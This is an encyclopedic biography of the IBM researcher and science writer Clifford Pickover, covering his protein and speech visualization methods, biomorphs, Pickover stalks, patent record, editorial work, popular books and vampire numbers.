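# Clifford Pickover: From Yale Biophysics to IBM Research and Popular Science

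## Training at Yale and research at IBM

Clifford A. Pickover (born August 15, 1957) is an American researcher, inventor and science writer. He received a doctorate in molecular biophysics from Yale University in 1982, then joined IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center in Yorktown Heights, New York, where he worked for decades. On his website, Pickover reports more than 50 books and more than 830 US patents. Much of his technical work is in scientific visualization, which turns data or equations into pictures so that people can see patterns in them. He visualized proteins, speech, DNA and, most famously, simple formulas on complex numbers.

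The Encyclopedia.com entry *Pickover, Clifford A. 1957-* lists a bachelor's degree from Franklin and Marshall College in 1978, a master's degree (MPhil) from Yale in 1980, the Yale doctorate in 1982 and a post as research staff member at IBM from that year. According to the IT History Society, Pickover finished the four-year college program in three, which is consistent with a degree at 20. The society also reports that he started in IBM's speech synthesis group and later moved to design-automation workstations, where he wrote code for the IntelliStation, IBM's high-end personal computer.

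It is unclear when Pickover left IBM. Neither his website nor his publishers' biographies give a year, so his patent counts have to serve as a rough guide to the date. Microcosm Publishing's undated author page, *Clifford A. Pickover*, lists over 300 patents and describes him as still employed at the Watson center and still editing the IBM Journal of Research and Development. Edge's *Clifford Pickover* lists more than 425 patents and describes the editorship as over, though he may still have worked at IBM. Hachette Book Group's *Clifford A. Pickover* lists more than 800 patents and describes his whole IBM career in the past tense. Publishers often leave old biographies online, so the counts give only a loose range for his departure.

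### X-ray scattering at Yale

Most detailed protein structures of the time came from crystals, in which the molecules sit in fixed, repeating positions. In a living cell, proteins float in water and may take somewhat different shapes. Solution scattering is one way to check. A beam of X-rays passes through dissolved protein, the electrons in each molecule scatter a little of it, and film or a detector records how much arrives at each angle. Because the molecules point in every direction, the recorded pattern is an average over all orientations. It therefore depends on the distances between pairs of points inside the molecule, but not on their directions.

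The standard formula for the scattered intensity is

I(q) ∝ sum over r of P(r) · sin(qr)/(qr)

where q grows with the scattering angle and P(r) is the length distribution, a tally of how many pairs of points lie a distance r apart, weighted by how strongly they scatter. A structural model fixes P(r), and P(r) fixes the curve that an experimenter should see.

The remaining step is to compute P(r) from the model. Pickover and Engelman (1982), in *On the interpretation and prediction of X‐ray scattering profiles of biomolecules*, used a Monte Carlo (random sampling) procedure. In outline, such a program picks two points in the model at random, measures the distance between them, adds one to the count for that distance and repeats. A protein of a thousand atoms has about half a million pairs, but the shape of the distribution becomes clear well before the program has sampled them all. The formula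 then converts the counts into a predicted curve.

The predictions held to a resolution of about 5 ångströms, or half a nanometer. A bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 ångströms long, so the method could describe the overall shape of a protein and the packing of its larger parts, but not single atoms. Pickover and Engelman tested it on two small, well-studied proteins, lysozyme from chicken egg white and bovine pancreatic trypsin inhibitor (BPTI), and found that the overall features of the predicted curves matched those of curves recorded on film. To see how a protein's own motion affects the measurement, they also took successive snapshots of BPTI, 0.147 trillionths of a second apart, from another group's computer simulation and calculated a scattering curve for each.

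They proposed using computed curves to compare rival models. A researcher who suspects that a protein changes shape in solution can compute a curve from each candidate structure and see which fits the measurement. The test is better at ruling models out than at confirming them, because two different structures can have nearly the same distribution of lengths.

### Pictures of proteins, speech and DNA

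Pickover continued to study protein motion at IBM. *Spectrographic Representation of Globular Protein Breathing Motions* (1984), a two-page paper in Science, deals with slow motions in which atoms from many parts of a protein move together and the whole molecule swells and shrinks slightly. To follow these motions, he tracked a single number, the radius of gyration, which is the root-mean-square distance of the protein's atoms from their common center. Plotted over time, this number fluctuates like a sound wave, so it can be analyzed with tools from speech research. A spectrogram divides the signal into short stretches, measures the strength of each frequency in each stretch, and plots the results by time and frequency. It was meant to show which slow vibrations were present and when, because a single averaged spectrum would blur them together.

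Later groups continued to study these motions, but with other methods. Lee Makowski and colleagues, using the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility near Chicago, reported in 2008 that crowding proteins together in solution inhibits their breathing. Andrea Markelz's group measured the vibrations of lysozyme with terahertz microscopy and found, according to the University at Buffalo's *The symphony of life, revealed* (2014), that they persist like the ringing of a bell, where scientists had expected them to die away quickly. The work closest to Pickover's approach is a set of simulations at Arizona State University, described in The Scientist's *The Rhythms of Life*, which identify slow vibrations in a protein's natural fluctuations. The 1984 paper was thus an early look at a subject that researchers still study, but these later projects are weak evidence that anyone adopted the spectrogram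 itself.

Pickover's *A Monte Carlo Approach* (1986) used random sampling of the kind he had used on proteins to quickly measure self-similarity, the tendency of a shape to look alike at different magnifications. His example was the graph of a speech waveform.

His symmetrized dot patterns, from the same year, turned out to be more useful. A digital recording is a long list of samples, each giving the height of the sound wave at one instant. Pickover's method makes every sample into a dot, using the sample's own height for the distance from the center and the height of a neighboring sample for the angle. González, Fernández-Oro and colleagues, in *Symmetrized dot pattern analysis for the unsteady vibration state*, give the mapping as

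radius: r(i) = (x(i) − min) / (max − min)

angle: θ(i) = θ₀ ± ξ · (x(i + L) − min) / (max − min)

Here x(i) is the i-th sample, and min and max are the lowest and highest values in the recording. L is the lag (how many samples ahead to look), and ξ is a gain that sets how far the dots can spread. θ₀ is the direction of a mirror line; there are usually six, 60 degrees apart. Pickover used a lag of one.

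Suppose the samples run from −1 to 1, the gain is 50 degrees, and a sample of 0.5 comes just before one of −0.2. The radius is 1.5/2 = 0.75 and the angle is 50 × 0.8/2 = 20 degrees. The program puts a dot three quarters of the way out, 20 degrees to either side of each mirror line, which makes twelve dots for one sample. Thousands of samples form a pattern like a snowflake. In a smooth sound, neighboring samples are almost equal, so the angle increases with the radius and the dots fall along thin curved arms. In a hiss, neighboring samples have little relation to each other, so the dots scatter into a haze. The sixfold repetition makes two patterns easier to tell apart by eye, though it adds no information.

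Pickover intended the snowflakes for characterizing speech, but they were later used to study machinery, with samples from a microphone or vibration sensor. González and colleagues list studies of ventilation fans, ball bearings and diesel engines, going back to 2000. In their own experiment, they blocked part of a fan or stuck small metal pieces weighing 1.6 grams to its blades, and could distinguish the faults by their patterns only after tuning the settings. Their best lag was six. Other groups had tried values from 1 to 50, and nobody had a better way of choosing the lag than trial and error.

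The patterns can also be hard to tell apart by eye, and software is starting to replace people in reading them. Diwakar and Manivannan (2019), in *Symmetrised dot pattern technique for fault diagnosis in a spur gear assembly*, simulated healthy and cracked gears and could see the difference between them, but the patterns for a cracked gear at two different speeds looked much the same. They suggested using image-processing software in such cases. Wang, Xu and Yan (2019), in *Bearing fault diagnosis based on visual symmetrized dot pattern and CNNs*, used a neural network to classify the patterns. *Rolling bearing fault detection using symmetrized dot pattern indices* (2026) also combines the method with a network, and notes that engineers have used the method increasingly in recent years.

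DNA posed a different problem, since a sequence is a string drawn from four letters, with no height to plot. In his "DNA vectorgrams" of 1987, Pickover used the letters to direct a path across a flat lattice, and he applied the method to cancer genes. Repeated stretches of sequence trace the same shape, and a run unusually rich in certain bases pulls the path to one side. A successor, *DNA and protein tetragrams*, works in three dimensions, with each base or amino acid becoming a step through a chain of connected tetrahedra. He went furthest in *Computer-drawn faces characterizing nucleic acid sequences*, where statistics of a sequence control the features of a cartoon face, a method the abstract describes as "rather unorthodox".

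All three rested on the idea that people take in shapes faster than letters. When people are given biological data as numbers and letters, Pickover wrote in a passage the IT History Society quotes, "they will take in the information at a snail's pace". That seems right, but a path or a face shows only the features its drawing rule responds to, and a striking shape still needs a statistical test before it counts as a finding. Other researchers published DNA walks with different rules in the 1990s. It is hard to say how much Pickover's influenced them, and the vectorgrams have far less documented use than the dot patterns.

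### Biomorphs

Pickover became known among hobbyist programmers for biomorphs, computer pictures that resemble microbes but come from an equation rather than measurements. A program makes each one by repeatedly applying a simple formula to complex numbers and using Pickover's test to determine which points to color. He introduced them in *Biomorphs* (Pickover, 1986), which some later citations date to 1987. The biologist Richard Dawkins was using the same word at about the same time for shapes he bred by an unrelated procedure.

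A complex number has the form x + iy, where i is the square root of −1. The real part x and the imaginary part y act as coordinates, so each pixel on a screen corresponds to one complex number. The procedure for the formula z³ + c is as follows.

1. Choose a constant c for the whole picture, and take the pixel's own number as the starting value of z.
2. Replace z with z³ + c, and keep doing so.
3. Stop when z is further from zero than a chosen threshold, or after a fixed number of rounds.
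4. Look at the last z. If its real part or its imaginary part is smaller than the threshold, ignoring signs, color the pixel as part of the creature. Otherwise leave it as background.

Only the last step is unusual. An ordinary fractal program colors a pixel by the number of rounds it took to escape, as the fractal-software note *Biomorphs* (2021) explains. That note recommends a high threshold and mentions 100 as an automatic setting. A threshold of 10 keeps the arithmetic short. With c = 0.5, two neighboring starting points go like this:

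| Round | Start at 1 + 0.1i | Start at 1 + 0.15i |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.47 + 0.30i | 1.43 + 0.45i |
| 2 | 3.28 + 1.91i | 2.58 + 2.66i |
| 3 | −0.12 + 54.80i | −37.11 + 34.39i |

The numbers that began at 1 + 0.1i and 1 + 0.15i both escape in the third round, at distances of about 55 and 51 from zero, so an ordinary program would give them the same color. Under Pickover's test, the first number's pixel becomes part of the creature because its real part ends at only −0.12, while the second's stays blank because both its parts are well above 10.

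This also explains why the shapes look like microbes. Points that never escape pass the test automatically and form a solid body. The escaping points that pass have landed in a cross-shaped region, made up of a band along each axis. Cubing a complex number triples its angle, so three separate directions lead into each arm of the cross after one round, nine after two, and so on. On the screen, these become fringes of fine hairs around the body, like the cilia of a single-celled animal. The resemblance is geometric, and the formula doesn't model growth or heredity.

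Bourke (1991), in *Biomorphs*, lists other formulas that work, including z⁵ + c, sin(z) + z² + c and zᶻ + z⁶ + c. He also repeats the story that the discovery came from a coding error. According to a CodeProject tutorial, Pickover confused the operators OR and AND in the final test. This is at least technically plausible, because requiring both parts to be small would remove the arms of the cross and the hairs with them, leaving little more than the plain outline of the body. A. K. Dewdney's column in Scientific American brought the method to a wide audience in July 1989.

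### Pickover stalks

The Mandelbrot set, which Benoit Mandelbrot had pictured in detail at the same IBM center in 1980, comes from a similar loop, but z always starts at zero and each pixel gives the value of c in the formula z² + c. If the successive values of z, called the orbit, stay within bounds forever, c belongs to the set. Programs usually color all such points solid black because they have no escape time on which to base a color.

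Pickover proposed looking at how the orbits inside the set behave. In each round, the program measures the distance from z to the nearer axis, which is the smaller of its real and imaginary parts with signs ignored, and keeps the lowest value so far. For c = −0.2 + 0.5i, the orbit runs −0.20 + 0.50i, −0.41 + 0.30i, −0.12 + 0.25i, −0.25 + 0.44i, and then spirals in toward a point near −0.25 + 0.33i. It comes closest to an axis in the third round, when it is 0.12 from the vertical one. (The starting zero lies on both axes, so it does not count.) The program then colors the pixel by the logarithm of that distance, which makes the difference between 0.01 and 0.001 as visible as the one between 0.1 and 0.01.

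The bright, crossing stems that appear are Pickover stalks, and the first few are easy to find by hand. After one round z equals c, which lies on an axis whenever c does, so the first stalks form a cross. After two rounds z equals c² + c. With c = x + iy, the real part is x² − y² + x, which is zero along a hyperbola. The imaginary part is y(2x + 1), which is zero along the horizontal axis and the vertical line x = −1/2. Each further round adds curves of higher degree that bend more tightly. A point close to any of these curves has an orbit that nearly touches an axis at some stage, so the coloring thickens each curve into a stalk.

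The program also uses the axes to draw biomorphs, but it checks only the last value of z, whereas for stalks it checks the whole orbit. Linas Vepstas, a programmer who had sent Pickover related pictures in 1988, later credited him with the idea of measuring how close an orbit comes to the axes. Fractal artists have since replaced the two axes with points, circles and flower shapes, and call the general technique an orbit trap. These colorings don't change which points belong to the Mandelbrot set, but they let programmers draw patterns in the part that used to be black.

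## Patents and editorial work

Few of Pickover's patents concern fractals or proteins. The first, from 1992, covers a three-dimensional computer mouse in the form of a finger ring. His own list of early patents, *Random Sampling of Recent Cliff Pickover Patents*, also includes ways to make icons, cursors and menus easier to use. Later patents cover virtual worlds, drones, self-driving cars and blockchain. A few are odder, such as a "Lie vault" and a car horn that learns which honks are effective.

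### How the total grew

Patent Leaderboard, a database of US patents with data through the end of 2025, lists 836 under Clifford Pickover's name, the latest from December 3, 2024. His website's figure of more than 830 is therefore accurate. The exact number depends on whether one counts a reissue (a corrected version of a patent he already had), which the database includes, and a 2018 patent under the name *Cliff Pickover*, which it lists separately.

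The database also dates every grant, so readers can work out when the figures in Pickover's biographies first became true. Most of these biographies are undated, including one on the book site LibraryThing and one on Google Play.

| Biography | Patents stated | When Pickover reached that number |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia.com | almost a dozen | 1998 |
| LibraryThing | over 40 | spring 2006 |
| IT History Society | over 170 | between September 2010 and September 2014 |
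| Microcosm Publishing | over 300 | between February 2016 and January 2018 |
| Edge | more than 425 | between February 2016 and January 2018 |
| Google Play | more than 450 | between January and April 2018 |
| Hachette Book Group | more than 800 | between October 2018 and August 2022 |
| Pickover's website | more than 830 | June 2024 |

The biographies may be later than these dates. For example, the Encyclopedia.com entry lists a book from 2007. According to Patent Leaderboard, Pickover had 45 patents by then, about four times the number in the entry.

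Pickover accumulated patents slowly at first, with 61 by September 2010 and 236 by April 2015. By August 2022 he had 812, so more than two thirds of his total came in a little over seven years. He has received only 24 since then.

Pickover was working at IBM in 2018, when the company received a record 9,100 US patents and ranked first for the 26th year (Roberts, 2019, *IBM Tops 2018 Patent List as A.I. and Quantum Computing Gain Prominence*). At least 75 patents naming him were issued between late January and late October of that year. If nearly all of them belonged to IBM, he was named on about one in every 120 of the company's 2018 patents, not counting any issued in the remaining months.

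IBM also gave Pickover awards for his inventions. The Encyclopedia.com entry lists sixteen "invention achievement awards," and the IT History Society lists more than 100. Both list three research division awards and four external honors, so only the invention awards seem to have increased as he patented more.

Most of the recent growth in his patent count probably comes from inventions he made during his IBM years, since patents take time to be granted. IBM applied for one of his self-driving-car patents in September 2016 and received it in October 2018. Some of the newest patents also continue much older work. In 2022 Pickover received a patent on viral marketing in virtual worlds with Rick Hamilton, his co-inventor on many virtual-world patents since 2010.

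The clearest exceptions are two patents belonging to Pryon, an artificial intelligence company. Pryon first applied for one of them in February 2019. This suggests that Pickover had left IBM by then, since a company like IBM normally owns what its researchers invent.

### What the number measures

To get a US patent, an idea has to be new, "supposed to be useful" and nonobvious, as IBM's Philip Emma explains in the magazine IEEE Micro. The application must describe how to carry out the idea, but nobody has to build or sell anything.

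A patent with several inventors counts in full for each of them. Pickover's 25 newest patents all have co-inventors and list an average of 3.9 people, including him. If that average held for his whole career, splitting the credit equally would reduce his 836 patents to about 214. Hamilton's total of 1,067, also from Patent Leaderboard, includes many of the same patents.

One invention can also lead to several patents. An inventor or owner can file for a continuation patent, which makes new claims on an invention described in an earlier application. Five patents from 2018 to 2024 share the title "Controlling driving modes of self-driving vehicles" and the same five inventors. A touch screen designed to limit the spread of germs led to four patents in 2018 alone, according to Patent Leaderboard's *Issued Patents 2018* and Pickover's own listing. Pickover has about 550 patent families, counting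 each original patent and its continuations as one family.

Pickover's patent total isn't the highest at IBM. Kangguo Cheng, a semiconductor engineer who joined the company in 2001, had nearly 2,000 US patents by February 2020, including 337 from 2019, according to *Kangguo Cheng* (Daly, 2020). Many of Cheng's patents also have four or more inventors, and a little over half are originals rather than continuations, compared with about two thirds of Pickover's. A more important difference is that IBM links Cheng's field of work to a product, the z15 mainframe processor, though Cheng estimates that as much as 70 percent of an inventor's work never reaches products.

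Pickover did not necessarily invent things for all the patent owners listed on his website, which include IBM, Google, Airbnb, Hyundai and the US Navy. The owner of a patent, or assignee, can sell it, and the inventors' names stay on it. In Patent Leaderboard, IBM is the assignee of 808 of the 836 patents. Microsoft has eight, which may include patents of LinkedIn, Nuance and Activision, all companies it has bought. Kyndryl has four, Pryon has two, and six other companies have one or two each. That leaves six patents for the 17 other owners on Pickover's website, so most of them presumably bought their patents later.

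Some patents probably changed hands when IBM parted with pieces of its business. Lenovo bought its personal computer division in 2005, GlobalFoundries took over its chip manufacturing in 2015, and its infrastructure services business became a separate company, Kyndryl, in 2021. The older biography on Edge says that 18 organizations "own" his patents, while the website now lists 29 that "have owned" them. This suggests a running record of past and present owners rather than a list of employers or clients.

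### Virtual worlds, cars and documents

In the late 2000s IBM took a strong interest in virtual worlds such as Second Life, where people meet as animated figures called avatars. Pickover, Hamilton and four IBM colleagues proposed a "virtual wish list device" that identifies an item an avatar wants to buy. The patent application became public on April 30, 2009, so IBM had probably filed it about 18 months earlier. On the technology blog Techdirt, theodp (2009) mocked the application in *IBM's Wishlist Includes A Patent On Avatars' Wishlists*, pointing out that IBM had boasted in 2006 of holding itself to a higher standard of patent quality than the law required. The patent office granted the patent in September 2010.

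Another of the group's ideas has a more obvious business use, which is to let a company show confidential material to its staff during a meeting in a virtual world while strangers are nearby. IPWatchdog's *IBM receives patents on augmented realities and virtual universes* (2015) describes a 2014 patent for this by Pickover, Hamilton, Paul Moskowitz, Brian O'Connell and Keith Walker. The system receives a request to restrict what avatars can see, bases the restrictions on employment data, and puts a virtual shield around the content. IBM spent $80,000 on a conference in Second Life for about 200 people, but there is no documented use of the wish list or the shield.

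His work on self-driving cars includes a way to keep sudden maneuvers from startling passengers. *Automatically providing explanations for actions taken by a self-driving vehicle* (Gordon, Pickover and Vukovic, 2018) describes a method in which processors use sensor readings about the road to predict the car's next maneuver, then tell the passenger beforehand what the car will do and why. IBM filed the application on September 15, 2016, and owned the resulting patent. No product is known to use it.

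Pryon's patent takes on a more familiar nuisance, the pages of terms and conditions that people agree to without reading. Nahamoo, Jablokov and Pickover (2020), in *Intelligent Document System*, describe documents that can answer questions about themselves. The main claim has three parts:

1. The system stores each document together with metadata, which is extra information about its contents.
2. It shows the document to a user and accepts questions or searches in ordinary language.
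3. It uses the metadata to find the relevant information and puts this on the screen.

Further claims cover answers that combine several documents, and software that prepares the metadata by picking out names and generating likely questions. The description goes well beyond the claims, adding that the system might warn people who are about to sign something similar to an earlier agreement, or note how distracted they are when they sign. Pryon first filed on February 18, 2019, filed an international application exactly a year later, and received a US patent in October 2023. Its Canadian application was still under examination when the Canadian patent office published its record. The fact that people now often ask chatbots about long documents does not show that anyone uses Pryon's method.

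The driving-modes patents have the best-documented later history, though it concerns litigation rather than use on the road. They passed to Granite Vehicle Ventures, a Texas company that owns patents but doesn't make products from them, according to Unified Patents' *$2,000 awarded for Granite Vehicle self-driving patent prior art*. Granite sued Tesla in federal court in Marshall, Texas, on December 6, 2024 (*Complaint for Patent Infringement*, 2024). It has also applied for a patent of its own in the same family, so Pickover's patent total can grow without any new work by him.

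Ex Parte's *Tesla Inc v. Granite Vehicle Ventures LLC* summarizes two of the patents in dispute. In the first, a computer monitors the car's sensors for faults. If a fault exceeds a danger threshold, the computer looks up a response in a table and carries it out. In the second, the computer also rates the competence of the human driver and of the car, and compares both ratings with thresholds.

Tesla asked the patent office to cancel many of the claims in both patents, filing the first challenge in May 2025. Unified Patents had already paid two people a $2,000 prize for finding prior art, meaning earlier publications or inventions that might show the second patent's idea was not new. A lawsuit shows that the owner thinks a patent is worth enforcing, but not that Tesla used the invention or that the patent is valid.

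Pickover's patent total is good evidence of persistence and of a talent for producing patentable ideas with colleagues, but it is very little evidence of their value. Assessing that value would require evidence of products, license fees or influence on later inventions, and most of his patents have no public record of products or licenses.

### The IBM Journal

Pickover was also editor-in-chief of the *IBM Journal of Research and Development*, a peer-reviewed journal that ran from 1957 to 2020. His paper on DNA vectorgrams appeared there in 1987, long before he became editor.

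His exact dates as editor are uncertain. John Ritsko was still signing a preface in 2010, and Pickover was signing as editor-in-chief by 2015. The Edge biography describes the editorship as over and gives a patent total that he had passed by January 2018. If that total was current when the biography was written, Pickover had stepped down by about then, about two years before the journal closed.

The journal published special issues on single subjects, and part of the editor's job was to explain them to readers outside the specialty. In a 2015 post, *Special Issue of the IBM Journal of Research and Development*, Pickover introduced an issue on POWER8, a processor for IBM's business servers and high-performance computers. The subjects he listed included larger caches (fast memory close to the processor); simultaneous multithreading, which lets one processor core work on several streams of instructions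 at once; and transactional memory, which treats a group of memory changes as a single step and undoes them all if another program interferes. He said the design was well suited to cloud computing and to analyzing large amounts of data. The post is partly publicity for an IBM product, which is hard to avoid when a company publishes research on its own machines.

### Other journals, collections and puzzle columns

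Pickover was also an associate editor of *Computers and Graphics* and *Computers in Physics*. He served on the book review panel of *Leonardo*, a journal of art and science, from 1990 to 1992, and later joined its editorial board. *Pickover, Clifford A. 1957-* also lists him on the boards of the philosophy journal *Idealistic Studies* and of *Speculations in Science and Technology*.

He edited most of his research collections between 1991 and 1998. The same entry lists eleven titles, though two on biological information may be versions of one book, since they have similar names and the same publisher. The collections began with three volumes of *The Best of the Journal of Chaos and Graphics*. He edited *Spiral Symmetry* (1992) with István Hargittai, and two books on scientific visualization with Stuart Tewksbury. The second, *Frontiers of Scientific Visualization* (1994), covers subjects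 from fluid flow and plant growth to genetic sequences and distant galaxies. Most of Pickover's own visualization papers had applied one drawing rule to one kind of data, while the collections brought together methods from unrelated fields so that a biologist could use methods from astronomy.

*Chaos and Fractals* (1998) gathered ten years of research and was published by Elsevier, which also publishes *Computers and Graphics*. Pickover's own website, in *See Pickover books at Amazon.Com*, includes an excerpt he chose from a review in Scientific Computing World, whose reviewer thought the book would inspire both artists and scientists.

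Pickover wrote the "Brain-Boggler" puzzle column in *Discover* for many years and "Brain-Strain" in *Odyssey*, a children's science magazine. He also made puzzle calendars.

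## The popular books and their reception

Pickover wrote most of his books for general readers, in his spare time while working at IBM. The first appeared in 1990, and for some years he wrote or edited as many as four a year. The early ones suit readers who have a computer, know some mathematics and can spend an evening on them. He later built books around stories and puzzles, and published several on religion, prophecy and drugs. By 2009 he was writing entries that take a few minutes to read and contain hardly any formulas.

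### Recipes for home programmers

*Computers, Pattern, Chaos, and Beauty* (1990) introduced the public to the kind of work Pickover did at IBM. It covers the growth of plant tendrils, as well as speech sounds and cancer genes, both of which he had turned into pictures as a researcher. Pickover wanted readers to learn to see patterns by producing them on their own computers. In *Publishers Weekly*, Genevieve Stuttaford called the book "a tool for discovery and problem-solving" for scientists and mathematicians.

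Its successor, *Computers and the Imagination* (1991), has a wider range. According to *Pickover, Clifford A. 1957-*, it covers computer-generated poetry, palindromes, number theory and a simulation in which the reader tries to build a spider web that traps insects efficiently. Several sections outline a program or give a formula so readers can reproduce an example. Laurent Belsie of the *Christian Science Monitor* described the book as "a kind of literary flyover of the frontiers of mathematics." The description fits the book's weakness as well as its appeal, because most chapters are only three or four pages long, which is enough to state an idea and sketch a program but not to take the idea much further.

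### Stories around equations

In *Black Holes: A Traveler's Guide* (1996), the reader is the captain of a starship and investigates a black hole with the help of a first mate. The opening chapters each set the captain one calculation: first the hole's mass, then the circumference of its event horizon (the boundary from which nothing can return), then its tidal forces. An appendix has C and BASIC programs for readers who want to continue.

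The order makes sense as physics. The standard formula uses the mass to give the horizon's circumference, about 18.5 kilometers for every solar mass, so a black hole as heavy as ten suns has a horizon about 185 kilometers around. Tidal forces stretch the captain because gravity pulls harder on the captain's feet, if they are nearer the hole, than on the head. This stretching at the horizon decreases with the square of the mass, so the ten-sun hole would tear the captain apart well outside its horizon, while a hole of a million suns would let the captain cross without feeling much.

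Stephen Peters, reviewing the book in *Astronomy*, thought that anyone could play the game and that it might be a good introduction for children. Hazel Muir praised the book in *New Scientist*, writing that no other had "a storyline as bonkers as this one".

Reviewers were less happy with the same device in *The Stars of Heaven* (2001), a guide to astronomy with fictional characters. David Siegfried wrote in *Booklist* that "some serious readers may find it a bit much." Rebecca Johnson of *Sky & Telescope* found the story entertaining but thought that Pickover only partly explained some difficult concepts and that readers would need a physics course to follow some of the vocabulary. Johnson's complaint is more serious because the story should at least make the science easier to understand, while its charm is a matter of taste. In *Black Holes*, by contrast, the plot gives the reader a reason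 to do each calculation.

Martin Gardner, who began writing the "Mathematical Games" column in *Scientific American* in 1957, liked the approach. *Wonders of Numbers* (2000) consists largely of conversations between a Dr. Googol and his pupil Monica, and Gardner wrote that its readers "can't help absorbing a great deal of important math". He also praised *Black Holes* and *The Loom of God* (1997), a book on mathematics and religion. Gardner knew the field well, but Pickover chose which endorsements to reprint, so they carry less weight than an independent review. Pickover admired Gardner too, and later gave him an entry in *The Math Book*.

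Pickover also wrote novels. He published *Spider Legs* with the fantasy writer Piers Anthony in 1998 and the four books of his Neo-Reality series, including *Sushi Never Sleeps* and *The Lobotomy Club*, in 2002. SF Encyclopedia's *Pickover, Clifford A* describes the series as dramatizing scientific issues as thought experiments.

### Vampire numbers

Pickover's best-known contribution to recreational mathematics is easy to check by hand. A vampire number is the product of two smaller numbers that contain exactly its own digits between them. MathWorld's *Vampire Number* gives three conditions:

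1. The number has an even number of digits, and its two factors, called fangs, have half as many digits each.
2. The digits of the fangs, taken together, are the digits of the number in some order, with the same repetitions.
3. The fangs do not both end in zero.

The smallest vampire number is 1260, which equals 21 × 60. Its fangs, 21 and 60, together have the same digits as 1260, and only one of them ends in zero. Another vampire number is 1435, which equals 35 × 41. The number 126,000, or 210 × 600, meets the first two conditions but fails the third because both factors end in zero.

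Pickover (1994) introduced vampire numbers in the 20th of a series of puzzles, *Vampire Numbers*, which he posted on April 28 to sci.math, a mathematics group on Usenet, an early system of online forums. He took the name from Anne Rice's novels, in which vampires live unnoticed among humans, much as the factors' digits are scrambled in the product. He believed there were six vampire numbers with four digits, and asked readers for the largest they could find. He also asked for their names and addresses, and warned that he might publish their answers with credit.

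Two days later, a reader posting as Queenie listed seven four-digit cases, found with a C program. Arturo Magidin, a reader at Berkeley, then noticed that the definition allowed endless new cases to be made by adding a zero to each factor, which adds two zeros to the product. For example, 21 × 60 leads to 210 × 600, then to 2100 × 6000, and so on. Queenie thought this too trivial to mention. Magidin replied, correctly, that nothing in the original post excluded it. The third condition now does.

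Even with that condition, there is no largest vampire number. The products 30 × 51 = 1530, 300 × 501 = 150,300 and 3000 × 5001 = 15,003,000 belong to an endless family:

(3 × 10ᵏ) × (5 × 10ᵏ + 1) = 15 × 10²ᵏ + 3 × 10ᵏ

For every positive whole number k, the two fangs together have the same digits as their product, namely one 1, one 3, one 5 and 2k − 1 zeros. The second fang ends in 1.

Pickover had also asked whether vampires become rarer among larger numbers. They do, although their total keeps growing. According to MathWorld, there are 7 vampires among the four-digit numbers (about one in 1,300), 148 among the six-digit numbers (about one in 6,100) and 3,228 among the eight-digit numbers (about one in 28,000).

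In 1995 Pickover wrote about vampire numbers in the magazine *Theta*, in *Discover*, and in chapter 30 of *Keys to Infinity*, a collection of puzzles and curiosities about very large numbers and infinity. The chapter also defines pseudovampires, whose factors have different numbers of digits, such as 3 × 501 = 1503. Queenie had deliberately left those out. In 1997–98 F. W. Roush and D. G. Rogers published a formula for a family of vampire numbers in which the product is the first factor written backwards, followed by the second. Its first two members are 251 × 608 = 152,608 and 2501 × 4208 = 10,524,208.

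The property depends on writing numbers in base ten. In base 12, the equation 21 × 60 = 1260 becomes 19 × 50 = 890, and the product no longer has the same digits as its factors. People therefore learn little about numbers themselves from vampire numbers, which are much more useful as an exercise. The definition takes a minute to learn, a beginner can program the search, and the argument over zeros shows why mathematicians define things so carefully.

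### Religion, prophecy and DMT

Around 2001, Pickover's books began to move away from mathematics and physics. *Dreaming the Future* (2001) surveys methods of prediction, from astrology to reading the holes in Swiss cheese, and treats them as more enjoyable than accurate. *The Paradox of God and the Science of Omniscience* (2002) examines what would follow if a being knew everything. In a familiar puzzle about free will, God knows today that someone will drink tea tomorrow. That person cannot choose coffee without making God wrong, so it is unclear in what sense the choice is free. Pickover didn't set out to define God or judge any religion. *Publishers Weekly* liked the mixture of large questions and whimsy "at its best" but thought that "the overall execution is uneven."

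The magazine had a similar objection to *The Möbius Strip* (2006), in which Pickover starts from the one-sided loop of paper and moves on to puzzles, jokes, literature and cosmology. Its reviewer enjoyed the mathematics but found the passages on literature and the arts less successful. Gilbert Taylor of *Booklist* enjoyed the variety.

The furthest departure was *Sex, Drugs, Einstein, and Elves* (2005). Erowid's *Sex, Drugs, Einstein, & Elves* describes it as part memoir and part "surrealistic perspective on culture". The elves in the title come from reports by people who have taken DMT, a psychedelic chemical found in plants and animals. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Fundamental Perception of Reality Altered After Using Psychedelic DMT*, inhaling it causes intense experiences for up to 30 minutes, and users sometimes feel the presence of another conscious being, such as an angel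 or an alien. Pickover has written extensively about these reports, which describe "machine elves" and insects from a parallel universe.

There is good evidence that people have such experiences, and researchers at Johns Hopkins published a survey of them in 2020. A survey can't settle whether the beings exist outside the user's mind, since a vivid hallucination and a real visitor could produce the same answers.

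It is hard to tell how literally Pickover means his talk of other universes, because he uses the same language for arithmetic. In *A Passion for Mathematics* (2005), he calls numbers "portals to other universes" and compares visionaries with biblical prophets who "touched a universe inches away". In that book, at least, the phrase seems to be a metaphor for things human brains did not evolve to grasp. His DMT writings are best read as strange reports with added speculation, not as evidence for a parallel world.

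In 2012 the Committee for Skeptical Inquiry elected Pickover a fellow. The committee, founded in 1976 to investigate claims of the paranormal, cited the new fellows' contributions to public understanding of "science, reason, and critical inquiry". Skeptical Inquirer's *Six new fellows elected by Committee for Skeptical Inquiry* describes the position as honorary and says fellows advise the committee and its magazine. Pickover had earned the fellowship with articles on ESP and Nostradamus and a book about Mary Toft, who supposedly gave birth to rabbits. The election came seven years after *Sex, Drugs, Einstein, and Elves*, so the committee evidently did not consider an interest in DMT visions disqualifying. It was honoring his work as a whole, which does not mean it endorsed his speculations.

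Pickover defends such subjects by arguing that "fringe" research is educational and sometimes leads to important discoveries. In *Interview with author Cliff Pickover*, published in August 2009, he gave the mathematics blogger John D. Cook a list of things found by chance, including X-rays, penicillin, Teflon and Velcro. These examples are a good argument for curiosity but a weaker one for choosing fringe topics. Wilhelm Röntgen was studying cathode rays when he noticed X-rays, and Alexander Fleming was growing bacteria when mold got into a dish. Both were doing conventional research and paid attention to something odd.

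### The Math Book

*The Math Book* (2009) was a change of form as well as subject. It presents 250 milestones in chronological order, from 150 million BCE to 2007, each with a page of text on the left and a color picture on the right, so readers can start anywhere. The entries include the abacus, the murder of Hypatia, Fermat's last theorem, Rubik's Cube and the solution of checkers. The book omits the programs found in the early books and most of the formulas.

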